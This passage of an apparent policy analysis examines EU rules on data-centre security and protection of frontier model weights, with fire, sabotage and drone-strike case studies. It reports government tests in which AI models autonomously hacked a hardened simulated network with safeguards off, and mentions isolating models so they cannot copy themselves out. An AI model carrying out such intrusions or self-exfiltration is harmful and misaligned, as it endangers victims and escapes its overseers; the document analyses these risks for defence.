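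The claim of equivalence is only partly convincing. Both laws cover deliberate and accidental threats, and the NIS2 rules for data centres are more detailed than Article 13 and carry larger guaranteed fines. But NIS2 requires a provider to verify the background of staff in sensitive roles only "to the extent feasible" and provides no way to do so through the authorities. An operator that hires a technician from another Member State may have to rely on whatever certificate the applicant brings. The supervisor also differs, since digital infrastructure normally falls under the NIS2 authority, which is often a cybersecurity agency and may have few staff who can assess fences or fire-resistant walls.

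### What the Implementing Regulation requires of a building

Because Chapter III does not apply to commercial data centres, the main EU rules on their physical security are in point 13 of the annex to the Implementing Regulation. The three parts of point 13 cover utilities, environmental threats and access.

The European Commission requires providers to prevent failures of power, water, cooling or telecommunications from damaging or interrupting their systems. Where appropriate, they must monitor these supplies, test them, and sign contracts for emergency deliveries such as generator fuel. Under point 13, providers need only "consider" redundant utilities, although point 4 requires at least partial redundancy of facilities, equipment and supplies. Neither point specifies how many hours of fuel a site must hold.

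Providers must prevent harm from fire, flood and other threats, including deliberate ones, or reduce its consequences. Where appropriate, they set limits for conditions such as temperature and humidity and raise an alarm when a reading falls outside them. The recitals are more concrete, but they only suggest that a provider "should consider" a separate fire compartment, fire-resistant materials, extinguishing systems and an automatic link to the fire brigade. They list explosions, sabotage, insider threats and civil unrest among the possible dangers, but do not mention drones or armed attack.

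The rules on access are firmer because they lack the words "where appropriate". Every provider must establish security perimeters, control entry to them and continuously monitor its premises for intruders. The provider uses its own risk assessment to decide where each perimeter runs and how strong it is, so a wire fence and a reinforced wall could both comply.

### EN 50600

The European standard EN 50600 is more specific. It covers a data centre's construction, power, cooling, cabling and security, and it grades sites on two scales. Availability classes describe how well power, cooling and cabling withstand failures, while protection classes describe, among other things, who may enter each area.

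| Class | Availability | Protection against unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One supply path without spare components | Public or semi-public area |
| 2 | One path with spare components | Open to all authorised staff and visitors |
| 3 | More than one path, so that staff can repair one while the site runs | Open to specified staff and visitors; others need an escort |
| 4 | More than one path, and a single fault does not interrupt supply | Open only to specified staff with a proven need; others need an escort |

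The owner chooses an availability class for the facility after considering the cost of downtime. Protection classes apply to nested areas within it. For example, a class 1 car park might lead to a class 2 lobby, then a class 3 corridor and finally a class 4 server hall. The standard also grades protection against fire and against other hazards inside and outside the building.

A high availability class does not mean a site is well protected against attack. Two power paths keep a site running when a transformer fails, but one fire can destroy both if they share a room. The class also describes the building, not the data in it, so a class 4 site can hold the only copy of a file.

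No EU law in force makes the security classes binding, and EN 50600 is not among the standards that the Commission names as the basis for the annex. EU energy reporting rules do refer to parts of the series, to measure how efficiently a data centre uses power. For security, the standard binds an operator only if a customer, insurer or public funder writes it into a contract, although a supervisor may accept a certificate as evidence.

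### Strasbourg, March 2021

At 00:35 on 10 March 2021, the fire alarm went off in SBG2, one of five buildings on the Strasbourg campus of the French cloud provider OVHcloud. According to the *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, France's investigation bureau for industrial accidents, fire had broken out almost simultaneously in an inverter and in the batteries connected to it, which were in another room. This equipment supplies power between a grid failure and the start of the generators. A guard found thick black smoke at 00:37, and firefighters arrived at 00:59.

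Firefighters could not use much water while the building still had power, and cutting the power took a long time. The site had no easily accessible master switch. Staff disabled the backup power for SBG2 at 01:13 and the grid company cut the supply from a distant substation at 01:50, but the batteries kept supplying current for about twenty minutes. BEA-RI estimates that the site was electrically safe from about 02:30. By then the whole of SBG2 was on fire.

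The building's design helped the fire to spread. OVH had built SBG2 to draw in outside air for cooling, and smoke reached every floor within fifteen minutes. The building had no automatic extinguishing system, and the fire brigade did not have enough water until a fireboat arrived on the Rhine at about 03:00. By the time the fire was out at 10:02, it had destroyed SBG2 and four of the twelve rooms in a neighbouring building. A third building, behind a wall designed to resist fire for two hours, was less badly damaged. Nobody was hurt. At the peak, about 3.6 million websites were offline, and some customers permanently lost data because their backups were on the same campus.

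BEA-RI did not establish what started the fire. Its hypotheses include moisture and a fault linked to the previous day's maintenance on the inverter. It found that French environmental rules covered the generators and battery-charging rooms but not the server halls, and that the labour code required a fire alarm but no automatic extinguishers. In its reply, OVH (2022) stressed that the lack of an extinguishing system broke no rule. It also disputed the finding that the fire brigade had only one hydrant, saying there were two.

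Under the Implementing Regulation, OVH would have had to assess the fire risk and, if it judged extinguishers inappropriate, record its reasons. A supervisor who read those reasons before the fire could have challenged them. Without such an inspection, the building could probably have operated as it did. The rule on distant backups would have been more useful, although the annex does not make clear whether the rule covers a customer's files on a rented server when the contract makes the customer responsible for backups.

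The annex also covers power continuity at length but includes nothing specific about cutting power in an emergency. BEA-RI found that the redundant supplies and generators that normally protect a data centre can obstruct firefighters. A large AI campus has far more backup power to disable. OVH has since adopted several measures that no EU supervisor had ordered. It has started to install remote switches that cut power by zone. It also decided to fit automatic extinguishers at every site without them, raise the fire resistance of many areas from 60 to 120 minutes and, where possible, move battery rooms out of the main building.

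### Daejeon, September 2025

On 26 September 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire on the fifth floor of a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. Contractors were preparing to move the batteries away from the servers as a precaution against such a fire. The fire took about 22 hours to put out. The National Information Resources Service, which runs the centre, shut down hundreds of government systems, including postal banking and identity services. Restoring them took weeks, and in some cases months.

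The fire also destroyed a storage system that held 858 terabytes of civil servants' working documents. The system had no backup outside the building because officials had considered it too large to copy. Many AI training datasets would also be too large by that standard, though the weights of a finished model would not.

Lithium batteries burn differently from the lead batteries in Strasbourg. BEA-RI warns, based on an earlier investigation, that powder or inert gas can help against a fire that starts outside a lithium battery, with less damage to nearby electronics, but that if a cell overheats from within, only large amounts of water both extinguish the fire and cool the battery. That water can ruin nearby servers, which is a strong reason to keep batteries and servers in separate fire compartments. The Commission suggests such compartments in its recitals but does not mention lithium batteries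 there.

If a central government body ran a European counterpart of the Daejeon centre, NIS2 would cover that body as part of the public administration. The Implementing Regulation would apply only if the body also counted as a data centre or cloud provider, which is arguable where one agency hosts systems for many others. Public administration is also a sector of the CER Directive, and Article 8 does not exempt it. Unless the agency worked mainly in security, defence or law enforcement, it could therefore have the full duties on physical protection that a commercial operator would not have.

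Of all the EU rules, the one on distant backups would have made the clearest difference, because the documents would have survived the fire. The annex requires backup plans to follow from a risk assessment, so an official could still have classified the documents as unimportant. That would have been hard to defend for files that civil servants used every day.

### Berlin, January 2026

Early on 3 January 2026, arsonists set fire to a bridge carrying several high-voltage cables side by side over the Teltow Canal in south-west Berlin. About 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses lost power in freezing weather, and the grid company did not reconnect the last of them until 7 January. A left-wing extremist group claimed responsibility.

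The attack did not target a data centre, but a data centre in the affected area would have had to run on generators for about 100 hours. At 100 megawatts, which is not exceptional for an AI campus, diesel generators burning roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour would need about 2.5 million litres, or more than 80 tanker loads. The annex's duty to arrange emergency fuel supplies, where appropriate, is useful only if the supplier can deliver that much while hospitals and water companies in the same district are also asking for diesel.

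Some AI data centres do not need to run continuously. A developer can save a checkpoint, stop training and resume four days later, although its accelerators sit idle until then. A provider could reasonably decide that full backup power for training is not worth the money, and record that decision. The decision would be harder to justify for a hall in which models answer questions for a hospital. Even during a shutdown, the cameras, door controls and alarms need power, because without them the site is easier to enter while the streets around it are dark.

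The CER Directive would apply in full to the grid company, because electricity distribution is not exempt. But it was too early for the directive to help in January 2026, because governments had until July to identify critical entities and Germany's critical infrastructure law was still in parliament. Fences and sensors might have delayed the arsonists or alerted the police sooner. Separate routes for the cables would have helped more, since one fire could not then have cut them all. The duty to use proportionate measures could justify separate routes at a crossing that supplies tens of thousands of homes, but not along every kilometre of cable.

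Data centre operators can also learn from the bridge that two grid connections may not give a site redundant power, because both may cross the same canal at the same place. An operator can find this out only if the grid company tells it, and a grid company that has just suffered sabotage has good reason to keep its maps secret.

### Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, March 2026

In early March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company's confirmation that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike close to a site in Bahrain damaged the infrastructure there. The strikes damaged the structures and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’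 Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon because of the company's support for the US military.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another. This works well against a fire or a local power failure. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so recovery plans that relied on a second zone failed. The outages affected banking and payments, among other services. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports that drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March. Markovic writes that the loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline.

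At the end of April, AWS expected to restore its services within several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover any data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It said the damage in Bahrain was greater than its redundancy could withstand. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE and plans to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

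If something similar happened in the EU, point 13 would apply to the buildings, since it covers "intentional" threats without excluding military ones. But complying with it would probably not protect them. No supervisor could reasonably require a commercial server hall to withstand repeated drone strikes, and the rules on fences, entry and monitoring deal with people on the ground. Extinguishing systems would limit a fire but could add to the water damage.

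The rule on distant backups is more relevant. A provider whose risk assessment includes war could not rely on a second building in the same metropolitan area. Distant copies would have preserved the data in Bahrain. But, as in the Strasbourg case, the annex does not make clear who must make them, and TeleGeography notes that AWS customers are responsible for their own remote backups. A provider could comply by protecting its own systems and warning customers to protect theirs, but customers who ignored the warning would still lose their data.

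A developer with copies of its checkpoints in another country still needs thousands of free accelerators to continue training, and these are scarce. Recovery for an AI data centre may therefore depend on computing capacity reserved at another site, which is expensive. The annex calls for partial redundancy of facilities and equipment but does not specify how much.

### Where the operator's duty ends

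The CER Directive leaves defence, territorial integrity and public order to the Member States, and the EU treaties do the same for national security in general. Neither NIS2 nor the Implementing Regulation defines the point at which an attack becomes too serious for a company to be responsible for stopping it. That limit depends on the word "proportionate", which operators and governments can interpret differently.

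A data centre operator can install sensors that detect drones, but national law generally reserves jamming them or shooting them down for state bodies. It would also be dangerous for every large company to run its own air defence above a city. Operators can therefore argue that defending against air attacks is entirely the state's responsibility, as it is for a factory or a block of flats.

Governments can reasonably answer that the operator decides how much computing to concentrate on one site, how far apart its buildings stand and which customers it serves, and that these choices affect how attractive and vulnerable the target is. If the Revolutionary Guard's explanation is true, Amazon's work for the US military put the data of unrelated customers at risk. Kahn (2026) reported that analysts saw the strikes as a sign of a new kind of war, in which AI makes data centres strategically important.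 The operator cannot stop a drone, but it can spread its capacity, keep copies elsewhere and, up to a point, strengthen its buildings. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, though an underground AI campus would still need power lines and some way to release its heat at the surface.

Physical protection needs both the operator and the police. Guards and fences detect a determined armed group and delay it until the police arrive, but they seldom defeat it. If the doors hold for five minutes and the police take twenty to arrive, the intruders have fifteen minutes inside. An operator cannot tell how strong its doors should be without knowing the police response time, and no EU rule requires the police to commit to one. The operator could build for the worst case, but a small company might then pay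 for protection that a nearby police station already provides.

Dependence on the grid is a different problem because a third company owns the asset. The annex requires providers, where appropriate, to protect from damage the electricity and telecommunications services that supply their systems. The sensible reading is that a data centre operator must secure the equipment it controls, ask for separate supply routes and prepare for an outage. A literal reading could extend the duty to a cable bridge several kilometres away, but the operator has no right to fence or patrol it. The grid company is responsible for protecting the bridge under the CER Directive, and the police are responsible for investigating the arson.

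Even when it is clear who owns which equipment, the division can delay an emergency response. During the Strasbourg fire, someone asked the grid company whether its staff could cut the power at the substation that fed SBG2. The company replied that they could not, because the substation belonged to the customer. When its team arrived, the fire made it too dangerous to work there, so the company cut the supply further upstream. The two companies had no agreed plan for who would switch off what, and BEA-RI recommended that OVH prepare emergency procedures and practise them.

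Governments could settle part of the dispute by borrowing the "design basis threat" from nuclear security. In this document, the state describes the attackers that an operator must be able to resist, including their likely numbers, weapons and inside help. The operator pays for protection up to that level, and the state takes responsibility for anything worse. No EU law requires such a document for data centres, but governments could write one for the few most important sites and use their duty to share the national risk assessment to pass it on to the operators.

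Member States could also help to pay for protection. Article 10 of the CER Directive lets them fund critical entities where the public interest justifies it, subject to state aid rules, and the exemption in Article 8 does not remove this power. Public money would be easiest to justify for protection that mainly benefits people other than the operator's customers. For example, a second cable route that also serves the surrounding district would qualify more easily than a thicker wall around one company's accelerators.

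## The AI Act: protecting the most capable models and the machines that hold them

Unlike NIS2 and the CER Directive, the AI Act sets a security duty for the most capable AI models themselves. Article 55(1)(d), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for every general-purpose AI model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure.

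The article defines neither "adequate" nor "physical infrastructure". Under *Recital 115*, which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act website, protection should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, cyberattacks and attempts to get round a model's safety measures. Developers can provide this protection by securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, with both physical and digital access controls. The servers that hold a model are therefore part of its physical infrastructure, and the hall around them most likely is too. A nearby substation probably isn't, because attacking the substation wouldn't allow anyone to steal the model.

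### Which models the duty covers

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that accelerators perform. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would just pass the threshold, at 1.02 × 10²⁵. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

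The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses criteria such as the model's size, abilities and number of users.

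Designation is likely to matter more as training becomes more efficient. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold two years earlier using an eighth of the compute, and the presumption would not apply to the new model.

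The duty depends on where the developer sells the model, not on where the data centre is. A developer that offers its model in the EU has to protect the weights in Texas as well as in Frankfurt. Article 55 does not cover a data centre in Sweden that trains a model for sale only in Asia.

The AI Act is less clear about models that nobody outside the company can use. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, yet the recital calls for protection along the "entire model lifecycle". The two are consistent if a developer that intends to release a model must protect it from training onwards. On that reading, a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal research may have no duty under the Act to protect it. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography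 with models that were unreleased at the time, and a thief would want those models' weights at least as much as those of a public chatbot.

### Dates, powers and fines

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. From 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce the duty through its AI Office, the department that supervises general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

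Those powers concern documents and models. The articles granting them do not provide for inspecting buildings, so the AI Office would have to judge a data centre's fences and door controls largely from what the developer sends it.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaching its duties. The limit is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion and €15 million for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million. A facility operator that only rents out the hall cannot be fined under Article 55.

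### RAND's five levels

Like NIS2, Article 55 does not specify which attackers a site should withstand. Most discussion of this question uses terms from a report by RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attacker that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Main digital measures | Main physical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
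| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular updates, access logs | The ordinary security of a cloud provider's data centre |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews | Guards, logged and restricted visitors |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access to weights only through narrow software interfaces, two independent layers of defence | Frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
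| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers | More guards, a log of all access, no personal devices near the machines |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections |

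RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, including password theft, bribery and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another, so a developer with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen by a disgruntled cooling technician with site access. Level 2 does not cover such insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

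The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted on authorising at most a few dozen people to access the weights, a limit others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND therefore offers its lists as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard. It wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable.

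Few companies publish which security level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps some work on level 4. This one person's estimate suggests that level 3 would have been a demanding minimum for the EU to set.

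### How the Code of Practice dropped the minimum

The EU came close to setting a minimum security level. Under the AI Act, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55, and the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, would have committed developers to at least RAND's level 3 or an equivalent, with higher levels to follow as needed.

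The final text of 10 July 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), contains no such minimum. It instead calls for each developer to define its own "Security Goal", a statement of the attackers its protection should withstand. It mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that developers can compare their measures with.

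The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and it must take account of the current and likely future capabilities of the developer's models. A developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to target it should therefore include that service. But the developer itself decides which attackers to expect, and it saves a great deal of money if it leaves states out.

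There were reasons to drop the level. RAND had not written its benchmarks as a legal standard, and a fixed list from 2024 could become outdated while the Code still required it. A goal that changes with the model's capabilities can also be set above level 3. But without the level, the AI Office has no common scale. Two developers with equally capable models can describe their attackers differently, and the AI Office must work out whether the difference reflects real circumstances or a smaller security budget. Asking every developer to state which RAND level its goal corresponds to would have provided a scale and kept the flexibility.

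A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. But if downloadable models trail a closed model by only nine months, its developer can drop the security measures after that time, unless it has improved the model in the meantime. Article 55 itself contains no such exemption.

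### The measures in the appendix

Appendix 4 of the Code lists measures to meet this goal, most of them for weights that the developer has not published. The developer keeps a register of every device and location where it stores these weights. Devices that hold weights must raise an alarm if someone copies the weights to a machine the developer does not manage. The developer encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security, and keeps the keys in a dedicated chip. It decrypts the weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

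The appendix also covers model weights while they are in use, which the NIS2 rules on cryptography do not. Developers should use confidential computing "as appropriate", on hardware that can prove the protection is in place. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technique was valuable but considered it unready for production in mid-2024. The words "as appropriate" gave developers time to adopt it, but they have less reason to wait as the hardware matures.

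Only people and software that need the weights may access them, and the developer must check these permissions at least every six months. Security staff or automated tools review any program that can read the weights. Limits on the rate of outgoing data make it harder to copy a whole model unnoticed. The developer also restricts data centre entry to "required personnel only" and arranges regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices.

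The Code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to the model weights, and for staff training on recognising insider threats. It also treats the model as a possible insider. Developers must run models in isolated environments so that they cannot copy themselves out, and must check training data for signs of tampering. General measures, such as multifactor authentication, email filtering and timely software updates, overlap with NIS2.

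Developers must also test whether their security measures work. They should commission outside security reviews if their own expertise is insufficient, stage frequent mock attacks where the risk warrants them, test the integrity of staff, and keep a team ready to respond to alarms.

Much of this list matches the middle of RAND's scale. The sweeps for people and devices are in level 3, and confidential computing and integrity tests are in level 4. But a developer could apply every measure on the list and still fall short of level 3, because the appendix has no equivalent of RAND's two independent layers of defence, or of the elite outside team that tests a level 3 system with full access to its design and code.

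A developer may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, for example if its cluster does not support a particular technique. It may phase measures in as the model becomes more capable. The written justification for a substitute is important because that is where the AI Office would notice a poor one.

### Reports to the AI Office

A developer that signs the Code first writes a Framework, a general plan for managing the risks of its models. It must finalise this plan at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Framework describes in broad terms which security measures each level of risk would require.

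The developer gives the details in a Model Report, due when the model goes on the market. The report sets out the Security Goal, every security measure, how the measures meet the goal, and the reasons for any substitution. It also includes reports from outside security reviewers, where these exist and confidentiality allows. The developer may redact only what national security law requires it to redact. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update every six months.

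This timing fits a product better than a data centre. Weights become worth stealing in the later stages of training, but the AI Office may not learn how the developer protects them until the model is released. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days after release, and the interim report need not describe the security measures. By then the weights may have spent months in a data centre whose security no regulator has reviewed under the AI Act.

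Many developers fall outside NIS2, but the Code closes this gap for reporting thefts. A developer that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the model's weights, within five days of learning of the breach.

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list. Article 55 also binds companies that did not sign, but they must show in some other way that their protection is adequate. Samwald and colleagues state at the start of the chapter that signing is not conclusive proof of adequate protection either. The Code may still set expectations well beyond its signatories. CSET, a research centre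 at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

### One clause in a rented building

In a rented building, the Code's measures apply to the cloud provider and the facility operator only through contracts. The clause on physical access shows how much of the Code those contracts can leave out.

Suppose a developer in Paris trains a model on servers that a cloud provider has installed in a rented hall near Frankfurt. The developer has promised to restrict entry to required personnel and to have the site inspected. It does not control the doors or the guards, so it asks the cloud provider to accept both obligations. A small developer may have to accept standard terms and a copy of the provider's latest audit certificate, which does not have to cover searches for hidden devices.

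The cloud provider then needs the same promise from the facility operator. The NIS2 rules on supplier contracts help, but the terms they require depend on the cloud provider's own risk assessment. If the two companies signed the lease five years before the developer arrived, the operator can refuse to change it or charge for the change.

Even a willing operator has to decide which personnel count as required. Electricians, cooling engineers, cleaners and fire inspectors have reasons to enter, and on a shared campus other tenants' staff use the same corridors. The operator can search the hall but has no right to open the cloud provider's racks, where a hidden device would do the most damage. Both companies must therefore take part in a complete inspection, and the developer must combine their reports to know whether the whole site has been checked.

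If a contractor plants a device, the AI Office can act only against the developer. The developer can claim against the cloud provider, and the cloud provider against the operator. However, commercial contracts often cap liability at a sum related to the fees, far below the value of a leading model. Under NIS2, the operator must report the physical breach to a national cybersecurity authority, but no rule in the AI Act requires that authority to tell the AI Office. The operator may not know that the developer exists.

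These problems mostly disappear when a company trains its models on its own servers in its own building. For rented sites, the AI Office could ask developers to include the relevant contract terms in their Model Reports. Appendix 4 contains no instruction for developers to pass its measures on to landlords and cloud providers, but a developer that cannot show such terms has little evidence that it controls access to the data hall.

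### What the highest levels would demand of a site

Level 4 would change how a data centre works as well as who guards it. RAND concluded that ordinary software and general-purpose hardware could no longer be trusted at critical points, so some protections would have to be built into the machines. These protections are difficult to add once the accelerators are installed.

A hardware limit on outgoing data is one example. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the cluster that serves it sends users a million words a second, or about six megabytes. If a device on the only outgoing connection caps traffic at that rate, an intruder who took over the whole connection would need almost four days to copy the weights. An intruder who used only 1% of the traffic to avoid detection would need more than a year. A training cluster that exchanges terabytes with other sites could not work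 under such a limit. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether these limits are effective and affordable.

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training more efficient. These are harder to protect than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. At the top two levels, a developer might need isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals, staff vetted to government standards, a supply chain in which no single supplier sees the whole, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Protecting weights alone would disrupt daily work less because a company can keep them in one place.

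The study does not estimate the cost of these measures. It warns that buildings, vetting programmes and supplier checks take years to arrange, and that some measures may be impossible without a government's help. For example, a company cannot vet its staff against intelligence files. A developer planning a campus for 2029 would have to decide on shielding and isolation now, before it knows how capable its models will be.

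### Whether protection against non-state attackers is still enough

A goal limited to criminals and insiders rests on the assumption that only states can mount the most skilled attacks. Recent AI models have weakened that assumption. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on a test using Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI gave the network stronger defences than its earlier test networks had and did not plant a way in.

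Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April, and that simulation did contain a planted route.

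The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. The network had automated defences but no security team watching and responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold, although they had no login credentials. The network was also smaller than most companies' and contained no cloud systems or real users. But the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

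The absence of defenders in the tests matters most for a data centre with a good security team. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses, but scored almost the same on tests of evading detection (52% compared with 51%). Its attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular tested the older Astra model, so GPT-6.2 Astra may do better, but the finding supports the Code's requirement for a team that monitors alarms, because such a team can stop a fast, noisy intruder by cutting the connection.

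AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. A thief would run the model without them too, so the test gives a fair idea of what a criminal group would gain by stealing such a model. The result is less alarming for attacks through OpenAI's public service, where the safeguards apply. Under OpenAI's own policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, among other possibilities, it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating for both Astra models.

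Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), writing that progress in frontier models changes "the risk calculus for all organisations". Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

A goal that covers only non-state attackers and insiders can still satisfy the Code if the developer has good reason not to expect a state to target it. However, such attackers can now do more. RAND's scale ranks attackers by resources and skill, with criminal gangs and state groups as typical examples. A gang that obtains a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards moves up the scale for digital attacks, but the model helps it much less with bribing a technician, tampering with a shipment of servers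 or getting past an armed guard.

Measures that depend on attackers being slow or unskilled have therefore lost the most value. A patching schedule of several weeks is harder to justify if a model can find and exploit a weakness in hours. Narrow interfaces, few authorised people and strict limits on outgoing data are more durable, because they leave less to attack. RAND's level 3 already assumes that intruders may know of flaws that nobody else has discovered or fixed. A developer that had reached that level in 2025 would need to change less than one that had only worked through the Code's appendix.

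### Cost and proportionality

Many developers would object that they cannot defend every site against the best attackers, and that the law does not require them to. The AI Act requires the Code's measures to be proportionate to the risks, and Samwald and colleagues allow smaller companies to report in less detail. A strict rule could also favour the largest companies. If level 4 restrictions took up a tenth of researchers' working time, and each researcher cost €500,000 a year, a developer with 1,000 researchers and a turnover of €20 billion would lose €50 million, or 0.25% of turnover. One with 100 researchers and a turnover of €100 million would lose €5 million, or 5%. A shielded building would widen the gap, since much of its cost does not depend on the size of the company.

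This is a good argument against requiring level 4 at every site that holds a model above the compute threshold. It is weaker for models that can break into hardened networks, because much of the harm from a theft could fall on outsiders. The stricter rule would often not apply to smaller developers, since their models are less likely to have that capability.

The AI Office could also ask a developer to run its strongest model, with safeguards off, against a replica of the network that holds the model's weights, and to include the result in its Model Report. At AISI's median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, a weekly test would cost less than $9,000 a year in computing. A real network is larger than AISI's test network, and staff to build the replica and fix the problems would cost far more than the computing, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training. The Code already calls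 for mock attacks where the risk warrants them, so the AI Office could ask for this test without waiting for a new Code. If the model failed to break in, that would not prove that the site is safe from a more capable model next year or from an insider with physical access.

No developer can reach Level 5 by spending more of its own money. RAND expected that level to require help from national security agencies, but Article 55 puts the whole duty on the developer and gives it no right to such help.

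## AI gigafactories: security as a condition of public money

The EU can also set security terms as a customer. In July 2026 it offered to buy computing time from up to seven AI gigafactories, which private consortia would build and run. The offer comes with conditions on ownership, access and protection, some of them more specific than anything in NIS2.

### What the EU is buying

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is the EU body through which the Union, participating countries and private members fund supercomputers. It owns or co-owns these machines, and a local host, often a research centre, operates them. An AI factory combines such a supercomputer with support for the researchers and companies that use it for AI. EuroHPC JU counts 19 AI factories in 16 countries, with an investment of €2.6 billion.

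The legal basis for gigafactories is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which amended the EuroHPC Regulation in January. Article 2(3c) defines a gigafactory by its ability to handle the whole lifecycle of very large models, from development to serving users. Only a recital gives a size, which is at least three to four times the processors of the most powerful AI factories. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) made that figure a binding minimum for bidders. The unit is the H100, an older Nvidia accelerator. The largest AI factory, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s.

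| | Medium-scale site | Large-scale site |
|---|---|---|
| Sites planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum accelerators, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU contribution per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum accelerators, full site | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU contribution per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing, full site | 120 MW | 150 MW |

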